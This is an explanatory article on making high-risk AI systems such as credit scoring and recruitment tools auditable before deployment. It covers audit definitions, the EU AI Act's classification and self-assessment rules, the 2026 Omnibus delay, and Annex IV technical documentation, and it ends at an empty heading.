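# Auditability of high-risk AI before deployment: documentation, traceability, explanation and audit standards

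## What makes an AI system auditable before it is deployed?

Banks use AI systems to score loan applicants, and employers use them to sort job applications. Such a system usually relies on a statistical model that its developer has fitted to past cases. Rejected applicants cannot check whether the system works properly, and the bank or employer may not be able to either if it bought the system from someone else. One answer to this problem is an audit, in which an independent person compares evidence about the system with stated requirements. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires an assessment of "high-risk" systems before they go into use, though not always by an outsider.

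An *ex ante* check takes place before a system is used, and an *ex post* or *post hoc* check takes place afterwards. Once a system is in use, auditors can examine records of its real decisions, but before then they have only the records of how its developer built and tested it. If the developer discarded those records, auditors have little to work with.

### Audit and auditability

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC define an audit as a "systematic, independent and documented process" for obtaining objective evidence and judging from it how far something meets the audit criteria. The definition appears in the 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 24970, *Artificial intelligence* (ISO/IEC, 2025), a standard on the records that AI systems keep while they run. The standard had reached its final draft by June 2026, according to *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026). ISO/IEC took the wording,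 which is not specific to AI, from ISO's general guidance on auditing, and the current edition, *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (ISO, 2026), keeps it.

The same draft defines auditability as the ability to collect the evidence an audit needs and make it available. A system can therefore be auditable without being good. For example, a scoring system that treats older applicants unfairly is auditable if its developer has kept complete records, because an auditor could use them to discover the unfairness.

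ISO/IEC adapted this second definition from a vocabulary for cloud computing. It covers evidence about the "operation and use" of a system, which suits a cloud service that is already running, but there is no use to examine before an AI system is deployed. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines auditability more broadly, to include development, testing, deployment and maintenance. An audit before deployment needs this broader definition.

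Auditability also comes in degrees, and a system can be auditable against one requirement but hardly at all against another. *Towards Auditable AI Systems* (Berghoff, Böddinghaus and colleagues, 2022), a white paper from a workshop of German security, inspection and research bodies, proposed scoring auditability from 0 to 10 for each technical aspect at each stage of a system's life. Traceability and risk management scored highest, because auditors could largely reuse classical methods, while security, safety, robustness and interpretability needed the most work. The scores were rough intuitions, by the white paper's own account, and are now four years old.

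### Criteria, evidence and access

An audit cannot start without criteria, which ISO defines as the set of requirements against which the auditor compares the evidence. They may come from a law, a contract, an industry standard or the organisation's own policy. "The system is fair" is usable as a criterion only once someone specifies which groups to compare, which measure to use and how large a gap is tolerable. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) gives the example of a claim that an image classifier keeps a required accuracy when its images contain a specified amount of noise. The claim is tested by adding that noise to the test images and measuring the accuracy. The auditor must also know the scope, meaning which system or components the claim covers.

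ISO defines audit evidence as records, statements of fact or other information that is relevant to the audit criteria and verifiable. A developer's assurance that its staff tested for bias therefore counts only once the auditor can check it. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) examines AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by calling other software. When an auditor checks an agent's records against a rule, the records may show that the agent complied, show that it broke the rule, or be insufficient to settle the matter. For example, a rule may require an agent to have a user's approval before it uses a certain tool. If the log has no field for approvals, it cannot show whether the agent obeyed, however many entries it has. Nian and colleagues prove this formally. The criteria therefore have to be set first, because they determine what the developer must record.

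Access determines how much of the evidence an auditor sees. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* distinguishes three levels:

- With black-box access the auditor can send the system inputs and observe its outputs.
- White-box access adds the inside of the model, such as its numerical parameters and intermediate computations.
- Outside-the-box access extends to code, documentation, data and the developer's own test results.

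An auditor with only black-box access could run the noise test above but could not find out where the training images came from. In *Auditing of AI*, a review of the field, Mökander (2023) notes that safety auditors in other industries depend on the cooperation of the organisations they examine and often struggle to get evidence. Mökander expects AI auditors to have the same trouble because intellectual property rights and privacy law limit what they may see.

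Who conducts an audit affects how much access the auditor has and how credible the findings are. In a first-party or internal audit, an organisation examines itself or hires someone to do so on its behalf. A second-party audit is done by someone with an interest in the organisation, typically a customer, such as a bank that inspects the company selling it scoring software. Third-party audits are done by independent bodies such as certifiers and regulators. ISO lists independence as an auditing principle for all three types, although in the 2018 edition of its guidance it asked for independence only "wherever practicable" and acknowledged that small organisations may not achieve it in internal audits. Internal auditors usually have the easiest access, and their findings can lead to repairs before release, but outsiders tend not to believe those findings. Verma and colleagues attribute this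 partly to organisations conducting internal audits in different ways and rarely publishing the results.

### Transparency, explainability and accountability

The related terms transparency, explainability and accountability are often used in place of auditability. Verma and colleagues use transparency to mean the availability of information about a system's design, data, decision-making and context of use. A system is explainable if people can understand how it works. This depends on the audience, since an explanation that satisfies an engineer may not help a loan applicant, and *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Herrera-Poyatos, Del Ser and colleagues, 2025) includes the audience in its definition. Nian and colleagues define accountability as the ability to determine whether a system complied with the rules and to assign responsibility if it did not.

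A system can be explainable even when the way it was developed cannot be audited. Suppose a lender plans to use a scorecard that adds points for income and years in the same job, deducts points for each missed payment, and approves a loan for everyone above a threshold. Any clerk could explain any refusal. But the developer kept no copy of the loan data used to set the points, recorded no tests, and overwrote each old version with the new one. An auditor therefore cannot find out whether the data left out some group of borrowers, or whether anyone tested the current version before release. The auditor could still run the scorecard on their own data set and examine the results.

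A second lender plans to use a neural network with millions of parameters, and nobody can follow how it arrives at a particular score. Its developer has archived the training data, every version of the model and the test results by age and sex, and lets the auditor rerun the tests. The auditor can therefore establish the error rate for each group and confirm that the results belong to the version the lender plans to deploy. This makes the system auditable even though it is not explainable. If one of the criteria is that every rejected applicant must receive a comprehensible reason, the auditor can also establish that the lender has no way to meet it.

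Verma and colleagues make the same distinction, describing auditability as the capacity for independent evaluation "regardless of whether" the system is inherently transparent or explainable. They still say that transparency and explainability contribute to an effective audit, and they list the opacity of complex models among the main technical obstacles to auditing.

Usage is less settled on how auditability relates to accountability. Nian and colleagues treat accountability as the goal, auditability as the property of the system that makes it possible, and auditing as the process. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues treat auditability as ex ante and accountability as post hoc. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, by contrast, applies auditability to agents during and after their operation, when authorised parties must be able to reconstruct and verify what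 an agent decided and did. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because nobody can later recover a detail that the system was not built to record and that left no trace elsewhere. Before deployment, an auditor can therefore check whether the developer has kept enough evidence to judge the system now and whether the system will record enough for someone to judge it later.

### From conditions of use to accountability

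Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues arrange these ideas into a sequence for high-risk systems. It begins with the operational design domain, a term from self-driving cars for the specific conditions under which a system is meant to work safely and effectively. These include the place of use, the users, the sources of data, the task and the applicable law. The domain of a credit-scoring system might be unsecured loans to salaried adults in one country, using data from one credit bureau, with a loan officer reviewing each refusal. Without this description, an accuracy figure means little, because the auditor does not know for whom the system has to be accurate. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues also want a system to recognise inputs unlike those in its training data, and either warn the user or decline to make a prediction. The credit-scoring system should do this when a self-employed person applies.

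Data quality belongs to the same early stage. One rule is that a system must learn only from data that would have been available when it had to make its decision. This rule is easy to break. For example, if a lender's files include notes that staff added after a borrower had fallen behind, a model trained on them will predict defaults well in tests but poorly in use, because new applicants have no such notes. An auditor who saw only the test score would miss the error, but might catch it by tracing the dates in the training data.

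The developer then builds the system to meet the legal requirements of the AI Act and the technical requirements set by an expert group that the European Commission convened. The technical requirements include human oversight, robustness, fairness and accountability. The same group also produced the ALTAI self-assessment checklist.

The auditor next checks the system against the rules of its sector, the rules for AI in general, and the specifications of the application itself, including the operational design domain and the quality of the data. A system that passes receives certification, an official statement that it meets the established standards. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues call certification the goal of this stage but also "understudied", since the standards it would rest on were still in preparation in March 2025.

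Accountability applies once the system is in use. The organisations responsible monitor whether it performs as designed, and when they find a problem they analyse the incident and limit the harm. The analysis may show that they need to redefine the operational design domain or collect better data. Each time an incident forces a redesign, the system has to pass a new audit before it is deployed again.

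The sequence is a proposal from an overview and position paper. No one has yet designed audit metrics and methods suited to each kind of use, as Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues acknowledge, and this is the hardest part. The sequence also depends heavily on its first step. A provider, the organisation that develops a system and puts it on the market, could describe the conditions of use so narrowly that the system passes easily, while the deployers who buy it work under quite different conditions. An auditor who doesn't question the description would then certify the system for conditions in which hardly anyone uses it.

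Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues claim that auditability is "required, yet not sufficient" for ensuring the responsible use of an AI system. The word "ensuring" matters because a lender could treat every applicant properly with a system that nobody can examine, but it could not demonstrate that it had done so. Nian and colleagues similarly argue that no agent can be accountable without auditability.

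A system can be auditable without being trustworthy. The evidence may be available but never examined, or an auditor may examine it and find that the system fails. Even a successful audit covers only the requirements that apply under the law, in the sector and to the application, and these may not include everything people mean by trustworthy AI. A deployer may also put a system that has passed to a use the auditor never considered. Nian and colleagues add that before deployment an auditor can inspect an agent's code and configuration, but not its behaviour in real use.

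### Does auditing improve organisations or only make them auditable?

Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, has argued since the 1990s that auditing changes what it audits. Verma and colleagues quote his description of audit as "an active process of making things auditable". *There is no such thing as audit society* (Maltby, 2007), a hostile reading of Power's 1994 paper, sets out his argument step by step. Under this argument, auditors shift from inspecting the work itself to inspecting the organisation's own system for monitoring it. The organisation knows this and arranges its activities to fit the inspection. Performance comes to mean whatever an auditor can verify, and the organisation gains legitimacy from having been audited, whatever the auditors actually did. Power concludes that becoming auditable in this way does not make an organisation accountable.

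This could happen with AI. A provider that expects the auditor to read its bias-testing procedure has a reason to perfect the procedure, whether or not that makes the model less biased.

Maltby answers Power on several points, first that Power declines to define audit and so can treat a company's accounts, a hospital review and an environmental inspection as the same thing. The worry about definitions applies to AI too: the German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* welcomes audits as a flexible form of regulation but finds the term "algorithmic audit" ill-defined. Power also leaves out the people who want effective audits and would gain from them, such as employees and creditors who could have cut their losses had the auditors warned them. Auditors do not invent all the rules they apply, either. British product standards, for example, help to identify electrical goods that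 could electrocute people. And audits that companies pay for can still embarrass them, as in 1997, when an audit by the accountancy firm Ernst & Young disclosed lethal dangers to workers making Nike shoes in Vietnam. However, that example does not show how often this happens, and Power's thesis concerns what audits usually do.

Mökander accepts more of the critique but views auditing more favourably. Power called financial auditing a "ritual of verification" that mainly produces comfort. Mökander argues that a regular, transparent procedure can build trust between parties with competing interests even where it cannot remove every risk. This defence works only if the comfort is justified. Mökander concedes that safety audits can become box-ticking and make accidents more likely by creating a false sense of security.

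Mökander distinguishes process-oriented audits, which examine a provider's governance and quality management, from technology-oriented audits, which examine what the system does with different inputs. Power's objection is strongest against process-oriented audits, where good paperwork may be enough to pass. A provider finds it harder to prepare for a test that the auditor designs and runs on the system itself.

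*Twenty-five years of the audit society* (Power, 2024) responds to critics with a model of how audit trails shape the organisations that produce them. *Auditability in the digital age* (Power, 2026) considers auditors who rely on algorithms of their own. Power warns that if these tools become one more app attached to the audited organisation's systems, the evidence is no longer independent of that organisation. He offers this as a provocation for researchers to investigate and has not measured the extent to which it has happened. For an audit before deployment, it is a reason to ask who produced each piece of evidence and whether the auditor could have obtained it without the provider's tools.

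## Which systems must be checked before deployment, and who does the checking?

The AI Act requires a conformity assessment before a high-risk system goes on the market or into use. The assessment shows whether the system meets the Act's requirements. For most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including credit scoring and recruitment, the provider does the assessment itself. The duty does not apply yet. For these two uses, it begins on 2 December 2027.

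### Two routes to high-risk status

Under Article 6 of the Act, an AI system can be high-risk through a product route or a use route. The product route covers AI systems that are products, or safety components of products, regulated by the EU product-safety laws listed in Annex I, such as those on medical devices, lifts and toys. Such a system is high-risk if the relevant law requires a third party to assess the product. One example is AI in robot-assisted surgery.

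In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act and narrowed the product route. Software that only makes a product more convenient or efficient no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The Act also no longer applies directly to machinery, and the Commission must now write matching AI requirements into the machinery rules.

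The use route depends on Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Only the specific uses listed under each area are high-risk. Point 4 covers recruitment systems that target job advertisements, filter applications or evaluate candidates, as well as systems for promotion, dismissal and monitoring at work. Point 5(b) covers systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or establish their credit score, except those that detect financial fraud. The European Commission's overview page, *AI Act*, gives CV-sorting software and credit scoring as examples of high-risk uses.

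A system's class depends on its intended purpose, which is the use the provider describes in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. The provider therefore has some control over how its system is classified. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, would limit that control. For example, if a company's terms of service exclude hiring but its advertisements show managers using its general office assistant to rank candidates, the assistant would still be high-risk. Providers also could not avoid the high-risk class by splitting a system into harmless-looking modules, because the draft would treat the modules as one system if their joint output materially influences a decision about someone.

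Adding a human reviewer does not change a system's risk class. The European Commission reasons that a reviewer does not change the system's purpose, and that the AI Act already requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Angene (2026) tells employers in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* that a tool that materially influences an employment decision may be high-risk even if a person makes the final choice.

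Point 5(b) protects people, not companies, so it doesn't cover a system that scores firms from their balance sheets. The draft guidelines also exclude the assessment of an owner who backs a company loan, since the company is the main beneficiary. These readings could still change, because the guidelines are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority. According to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026), the Commission planned to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026.

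### The exemption for minor tasks

Some software used in an Annex III area does very little. Article 6(3) therefore lets a provider treat an Annex III system as not high-risk if the system is meant for one of four tasks:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as converting scanned forms into text or finding duplicates.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished, for example by flagging contradictions in a completed report.
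- It detects patterns in past human decisions, or departures from them, and a person properly reviews its findings before anyone changes a decision.
- It prepares material for a later assessment, for example by indexing or searching files.

The provider decides whether its system qualifies for the exemption. Meeting one condition is enough even if some risk remains, so the provider does not have to show separately that the system is low-risk. However, the European Commission says the conditions must be read narrowly, because the exemption departs from rules meant partly to protect fundamental rights. Sorting school applications by grade level is a procedural task, but scoring them or labelling them "useful" is not. Finding the relevant legal provisions for an official is preparatory, but recommending how to decide the case is not.

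A system that profiles people never qualifies for the exemption. Profiling, a term from EU data protection law, means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their economic situation, reliability or performance at work. Scoring a person's credit is profiling, and so is ranking job candidates by their likely performance. The main systems in credit and hiring are therefore high-risk, regardless of how dangerous their providers think they are. Only peripheral software, such as a program that removes duplicate CVs, is still eligible for the exemption.

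A hiring tool can lose the exemption by profiling people other than the applicants. One example in the draft guidelines is a tool that looks for departures from a company's past hiring decisions. It could qualify for the exemption under the third condition, but it also evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters who conduct the interviews. This counts as profiling, so the tool loses the exemption.

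A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasoning before release, show it to a national authority on request, and register the system in an EU database. The European Parliament and Council kept these duties in the Omnibus but shortened the database entry, which no longer includes a summary of the provider's reasoning. The public can see which condition the provider relied on, but not why the provider believes the system meets it.

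### From the requirements to the CE marking

The provider of a high-risk system has to complete these steps before release:

1. It builds the system to meet Articles 9 to 15. These cover risk management, the quality of data, technical documentation, automatic logs, instructions for deployers, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.
2. It sets up a quality management system under Article 17, with written procedures for design, testing, data management and the reporting of incidents.
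3. It completes the conformity assessment under Article 43, either alone or with a notified body, an independent organisation that a state has designated for this work.
4. It signs an EU declaration of conformity and thereby takes responsibility for the system's compliance.
5. It affixes the CE marking, the same mark that appears on toys and electrical goods in Europe.
6. If the system falls under Annex III, it registers itself and the system in the EU database. Critical infrastructure systems go into national registers instead.

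The database entry includes the declaration but not the technical documentation. A rejected borrower could therefore find out that a provider has declared its scoring system compliant, but could not examine the evidence for that claim. The borrower may not know which system to look up, since private lenders don't have to register which systems they use.

An assessment covers the system as it stood at the time, so a provider that later makes a substantial modification must carry out a new assessment. Under the current definition, given in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, a modification is substantial if the provider did not foresee it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. Suppose a lender's model retrains itself every month on new loans. If the provider described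 this retraining in the first assessment and set limits on it, the monthly updates do not require a new assessment. Extending the model to self-employed applicants probably would, if the provider had assessed it only for salaried ones.

The duties can also pass to another company. A deployer becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or uses an ordinary system for a high-risk purpose. An employer that adapts a general chatbot to rank candidates would have to assess the result, even though it knows little about how the chatbot was built. The Omnibus therefore requires the original provider to hand over sufficient documentation, disclose known limitations and give technical access for testing. However, an original provider that has clearly ruled out conversion into a high-risk system owes none of this, which would leave the employer responsible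 for a system whose development it could not audit.

Some deployers must also do their own check. Under Article 27, a lender that uses a credit-scoring system must assess its effects on fundamental rights before first use and notify the authority of the results. Public bodies have the same duty for most Annex III systems, but a private employer that uses recruitment software generally does not.

### Who carries out the assessment

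For the high-risk systems in points 2 to 8 of Annex III, which include employment and credit, Article 43 prescribes internal control, a procedure that does not involve a notified body. Writers on AI auditing sometimes state, wrongly, that every high-risk system needs approval from an independent body.

| System | Who assesses it | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Credit scoring, recruitment and all other Annex III uses except biometrics | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
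| Biometric systems under Annex III | The provider or a notified body if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under Annex I | Whoever the product law designates, often a notified body | 2 August 2028 |

Harmonised standards, which are European technical standards that support compliance with an EU law, also affect the product route. Some product laws let a manufacturer that follows these standards do without a notified body. The Omnibus confirms that adding AI to the product does not remove this option, provided the manufacturer has also applied standards or common specifications that cover all the AI requirements.

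The Omnibus also lists the codes that define what notified bodies may assess. For Annex III, there are codes for remote biometric identification, biometric categorisation and emotion recognition, but none for credit or employment. A lender could voluntarily hire an outside auditor, but that auditor would not be acting as a notified body under the Act.

Internal control consists of three checks. The provider verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17, examines the technical documentation to judge whether the AI system meets the requirements, and verifies that the system's design process and the plan for monitoring it after release match the documentation. These checks are systematic and documented, but the provider does not have to assign them to staff who had no part in building the system. Without that independence, internal control does not meet ISO's definition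 of an audit.

A bank that builds a credit model for its own use is both provider and deployer. It can develop the model, judge it compliant and start using it without any outside review under the Act.

### Do providers mark their own work?

A provider that checks its own system has a financial incentive to pass it, because it has paid for the development and loses money for each month of delay. It also has room for judgement, because the Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but sets no figure. A provider of scoring software can therefore set the acceptable difference in error rates between men and women at a level its own system meets. Harmonised standards are supposed to reduce this freedom, but most of them are unfinished.

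Defenders of the arrangement can reply that too few outsiders are able to do the work. The Act's recitals contain a version of this argument, that professional certifiers have experience in product safety, while credit and hiring systems pose risks of a different nature. Knowing how to test a lift's brakes does not teach someone to find discrimination in loan decisions. If the Act had required notified bodies for every Annex III system, providers would have faced either long queues or certifiers who approved systems they did not understand, and Mökander's warning about false security would apply to those certificates too.

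This is a good argument for a temporary arrangement, and the recitals limit outside assessment "at least in an initial phase". The Commission can extend assessment by notified bodies to other Annex III uses, taking into account how well internal control works and whether the bodies have enough capacity. But expertise will not grow by itself if no provider has to pay for it. Using notified bodies would not completely remove the conflict of interest either, because the provider pays them.

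A second reply is that public authorities also check products already on sale, which is called market surveillance. The authorities can demand a provider's documentation and data and, under stricter conditions, its source code. They can also reclassify a system whose provider wrongly claimed the Article 6(3) exemption, and order a provider to correct or withdraw a system. For a bank's credit-scoring system, the authority is normally the national financial supervisor, which already knows the bank. The Omnibus gives the Commission's AI Office sole charge of many systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, such as a recruitment tool that a large AI company builds on its own model. Bodies that enforce equality law can obtain the documentation through the market surveillance authority.

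These powers make it riskier to write a dishonest file, but they do not replace a check before deployment. An authority usually acts after a system is on sale, and by then the system may have rejected thousands of applicants. The powers also depend on authorities that exist and have staff, and the European Parliament and Council gave delays in setting up national authorities as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules.

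The third reply is that penalties give providers a reason to be honest. A provider that breaches its obligations risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two, and the Omnibus extends this relief to somewhat larger firms. Such fines could deter a provider that expects to be inspected, but they are less of a deterrent if it thinks inspection is unlikely, so this reply depends on effective market surveillance.

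Self-assessment has no track record yet, because no provider of a credit or recruitment system has had to go through it. The EU did not demand more at the outset because expertise was scarce, but that does not show that self-assessment works. Its most useful result may be the documentation, which the provider must keep for ten years, because a supervisor can later read what the provider knew and which risks it decided to accept.

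Canada's federal government also relies on self-assessment but requires departments to publish the results. Under its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in effect since 2019, a department must complete a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment before it puts an automated system into production. The answers place the system on one of four impact levels. From the second level up, the department must also have at least one qualified expert review the system and must publish the review or a summary. The directive does not cover private banks and employers, so it is much narrower than the AI Act. Still, publication lets people object to the assessment before the system has done any harm, whereas in the EU the provider's file normally goes only to authorities that ask for it.

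### The delay and its critics

The Omnibus delayed the high-risk rules by 16 months for Annex III, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and by 12 months for Annex I, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026, the Council approved the law on 29 June, and both institutions signed it on 8 July. The Official Journal published the final text, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), on 24 July. *AI Act* (2025), a briefing by the European Parliament's research service updated in October 2026, dates the adoption to 29 May, but the Regulation gives the June dates.

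The lawmakers' main reason was that providers lacked the means to comply. The European standards bodies missed the Commission's April and August 2025 deadlines for harmonised standards, and by October 2026 they had published only one, on quality management. National authorities and the arrangements for conformity assessment were also late. The Commission's classification guidelines were due by 2 February 2026, but it did not publish a draft until May. *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, a report from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, attributes much of the haste behind the Omnibus to that delay. It adds that more than 110 European businesses were among those who lobbied for a two-year pause.

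Critics of heavy regulation think the Omnibus did too little. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and argues that Brussels merely bought itself time. On this view, the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are excessive, and delaying them does not make them lighter. The criticism is fair as a description of the delay, since Articles 9 to 15 survive largely intact, but less fair to the Omnibus as a whole, which also exempts most machinery from direct application and reduces paperwork for smaller firms. Nobody can judge from experience whether the remaining requirements are excessive until providers have tried to meet them.

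Others object that the delay leaves people unprotected. In a joint opinion on the proposal in January 2026, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor raised concerns about how postponement would affect fundamental rights. Discrimination and data protection law still applies in the meantime, but it does not make providers assemble the evidence that the AI Act requires before release.

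The delay also affects which systems will be checked after it ends. The Act generally applies to an older system only if its design changes significantly after the new rules take effect, and the Omnibus postponed that cut-off along with the rules. The European Parliament and Council specify that if at least one unit was lawfully on the market before the cut-off, the provider may keep selling the same model without a conformity assessment as long as the design stays unchanged. A recruitment tool first sold in November 2027 could therefore reach new employers years later without ever undergoing one. Systems meant for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030.

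The number of systems that escape the Act in this way depends on what counts as a significant change in design. Providers update credit and recruitment models often, so a strict reading would bring most of these models under the Act fairly soon. A lenient reading would give providers a reason to release systems before December 2027 and then change them as little as possible.

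## What must the documentation contain?

Article 11 of the AI Act requires the provider to write the technical documentation before releasing a high-risk system and to keep it up to date. The documentation must show that the system meets the Act's requirements, clearly enough for a national authority or notified body to judge. Providers assess credit and recruitment systems alone, so the documentation may be the only detailed account of their development that an outsider sees.

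### Annex IV item by item

Annex IV lists nine items that the documentation must contain at minimum. According to the European Commission's *Annex IV* page, the provider must supply them "as applicable to the relevant AI system", which leaves some room to argue that an item does not apply.

Item 1, a general description, covers the system's intended purpose, its version and how that version relates to earlier ones, the hardware and software it works with, and the user interface. An auditor can compare the stated purpose with the sales brochures, and the version number with the copy that customers will receive. If the documentation describes version 3.1 of a credit-scoring system and banks are about to install version 3.4, the test results may not apply to the newer version.

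Item 2, on development, is by far the longest. The provider explains how it built the system, its main design choices and the reasons for them, what the system optimises, and any trade-offs it made to meet the Act's requirements. An auditor can use this to question the system's aim as well as how well it was built. For example, a recruitment model trained on past hiring decisions is optimised to match those decisions, and the managers who made them may not have picked the people who would do the job best.

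The same item requires a description of the architecture, meaning how the software components feed into one another. Suppose a fraud filter removes some loan applicants before they reach the scoring model. An auditor who knows this will test both components, because testing the model alone would miss everyone the filter rejects.

The provider must describe where the training data came from and how it selected, labelled and cleaned them. The auditor can then check whether any groups of people are missing. For example, a bank has repayment records only for applicants it accepted, so those records do not directly show whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. Cleaning can also remove people from the data, since a rule that deletes unusual incomes as probable errors may delete seasonal workers.

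Item 2 also requires the provider to describe its test data and its measures of accuracy, robustness and potential discrimination. The provider must include the test logs and all test reports, dated and signed, so a provider that ran ten tests can't file only the best result. The auditor can check whether each report predates the release and concerns the right version. The rest of item 2 covers cybersecurity, planned changes and an assessment of the human oversight the system needs.

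Item 3 covers the system's performance and control, including its expected accuracy, both overall and for the specific groups on whom the provider intends it to be used, and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Results by group matter because an average can hide a large difference. If a scoring system misjudges 5 percent of 9,000 salaried applicants and 30 percent of 1,000 self-employed ones, its overall error rate is 7.5 percent, which may look acceptable to a bank that never sees the rate for self-employed applicants. Annex IV doesn't name the groups, so an auditor should also ask which ones the provider left out.

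Results by ethnicity or health are harder to check, because EU data protection law restricts the use of such data. Under Article 4a, which the European Parliament and Council inserted in 2026, a provider may process this data to find and correct bias if other data is not enough. But it may not pass the data to other parties, and it must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended. A later auditor may therefore find the test result in the file but be unable to repeat the test.

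Item 3 also requires the provider to describe the human oversight measures. If the provider writes that a loan officer reviews every refusal, an auditor can ask how many refusals each officer handles in a day and whether the screen shows enough information for the officer to disagree with the system.

The remaining items are shorter:

- Item 4 explains why the performance measures suit the system. If 5 percent of borrowers default, a model that predicts that nobody will default is 95 percent accurate and useless, so an auditor should not accept accuracy alone.
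- Item 5 describes the risk management system. The auditor can check whether each risk has a countermeasure and whether anyone tested it.
- Item 6 records the relevant changes that the provider has made. Comparing them with the planned changes in item 2 helps to show whether the system needs a new conformity assessment.
- Item 7 lists the harmonised standards that the provider applied. If it applied none, it must describe in detail how it met the requirements instead. The auditor learns here which criteria the provider used.
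- Item 8 is a copy of the EU declaration of conformity, which the auditor can match to the system and version.
- Item 9 describes how the provider will evaluate the system after release. Loans take months or years to go bad, so an auditor can ask what a monthly accuracy check would actually measure.

### Instructions for deployers and the ten-year rule

Under Article 13, deployers get instructions for use, but not normally the Annex IV file. The instructions must be concise, complete, correct and comprehensible to deployers. According to Osborne Clarke's copy of the amended Act, they must state the system's purpose, the accuracy the provider measured and expects, the circumstances that could reduce it, and known risks. They also cover planned changes, human oversight, maintenance, and how to collect and read the system's logs.

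The instructions give results for particular groups only "when appropriate", so an auditor can compare them with the technical file and ask why they omit a weakness that appears there. This matters to a bank using the system, because the AI Act obliges deployers to follow the instructions, and the bank can't allow for a weakness it doesn't know about.

For most Annex III systems, the provider must also put the instructions in the EU database. A rejected borrower who knows which system the bank used could read its declared accuracy there.

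Article 18 requires the provider to keep the technical documentation, the quality management records, the declaration of conformity and any papers from a notified body for ten years. The period starts when the system goes on the market or into service, so a bank that uses the same system for twelve years would still be using it two years after the duty ends. Member states have to decide in national law what happens to the file if the provider goes bankrupt. Article 18 doesn't list the training data or the trained model among the things to keep. Unless the provider archives them anyway, an auditor in year eight could not rerun the tests whose reports are on file.

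### The simplified form for smaller firms

Small and medium-sized companies may supply the Annex IV information in simplified form. The 2024 text, which the Future of Life Institute's *Article 11* page summarises, offered this option to small businesses and start-ups before the Omnibus. In 2026 the European Parliament and Council extended it to small mid-caps, which are somewhat larger companies with fewer than 750 employees.

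A company that chooses the simplified route must use a form that the Commission has to create. Neither version of Article 11 sets a deadline for the form, and there was no public sign of it in early December 2026. The Commission is further along with the template for the fundamental rights impact assessment, a questionnaire that certain deployers will have to complete. It invited comments on a draft until 15 January 2027 (*Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, 2026).

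Until the simplified form exists, a small provider should plan to write the full file. Notified bodies will have to accept the form, but Article 11 does not require this of market surveillance authorities, which are the ones likely to read a small recruitment-software company's file. It is also unclear how much shorter the form can be, since the company must still cover every element of Annex IV.

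### Where the lists came from

Researchers proposed voluntary formats for much of this information several years before the AI Act. Gebru and colleagues first circulated *Datasheets for Datasets* in 2018. They borrowed the idea from electronics, where manufacturers supply each component with a sheet describing its characteristics and recommended uses. Their version is a list of questions for a data set's creators about why they made it, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned the data, and who maintains it. Annex IV also uses the word "datasheets" in its requirements on training data.

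*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell et al., 2019) introduced the model card, a short document that describes a trained model's intended use, test results and limitations. Its main innovation was to report results separately for different groups and for combinations of them, such as older women. One example in the paper gives error rates by age and sex for a classifier that detects smiles in photographs.

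Around the same time, Arnold and colleagues at IBM proposed FactSheets, which document a whole AI service that may contain several models. They based FactSheets on the supplier's declaration of conformity, in which a manufacturer states that its product meets a standard. FactSheets also cover security and whether performance declines as the world changes.

| Annex IV content | Datasheets | Model cards | FactSheets |
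|---|---|---|---|
| Intended purpose and version (1) | Partly: uses of the data | Yes | Yes |
| Design choices and architecture (2) | No | Partly: the model only | Partly |
| Training data and origin (2) | Yes | Partly: a summary | Partly: refers to datasheets |
| Test results by group (2, 3) | No | Yes | Partly: bias checks |
| Human oversight (2, 3) | No | No | No |
| Cybersecurity (2) | No | No | Yes |
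| Choice of performance measures (4) | No | Yes | Partly |
| Risk management (5) | No | Partly: known risks | Partly: known risks |
| Changes (2, 6) | Partly: changes to the data | Partly: version and date | Yes |
| Standards and declaration (7, 8) | No | No | Partly: a voluntary declaration |
| Monitoring after release (9) | No | No | Partly: changes in performance |

A provider that already keeps all three has a good start on items 1 to 4. It would still have to write the account of human oversight from scratch and turn its list of known risks into a description of how it manages them.

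### Systems built on another company's model

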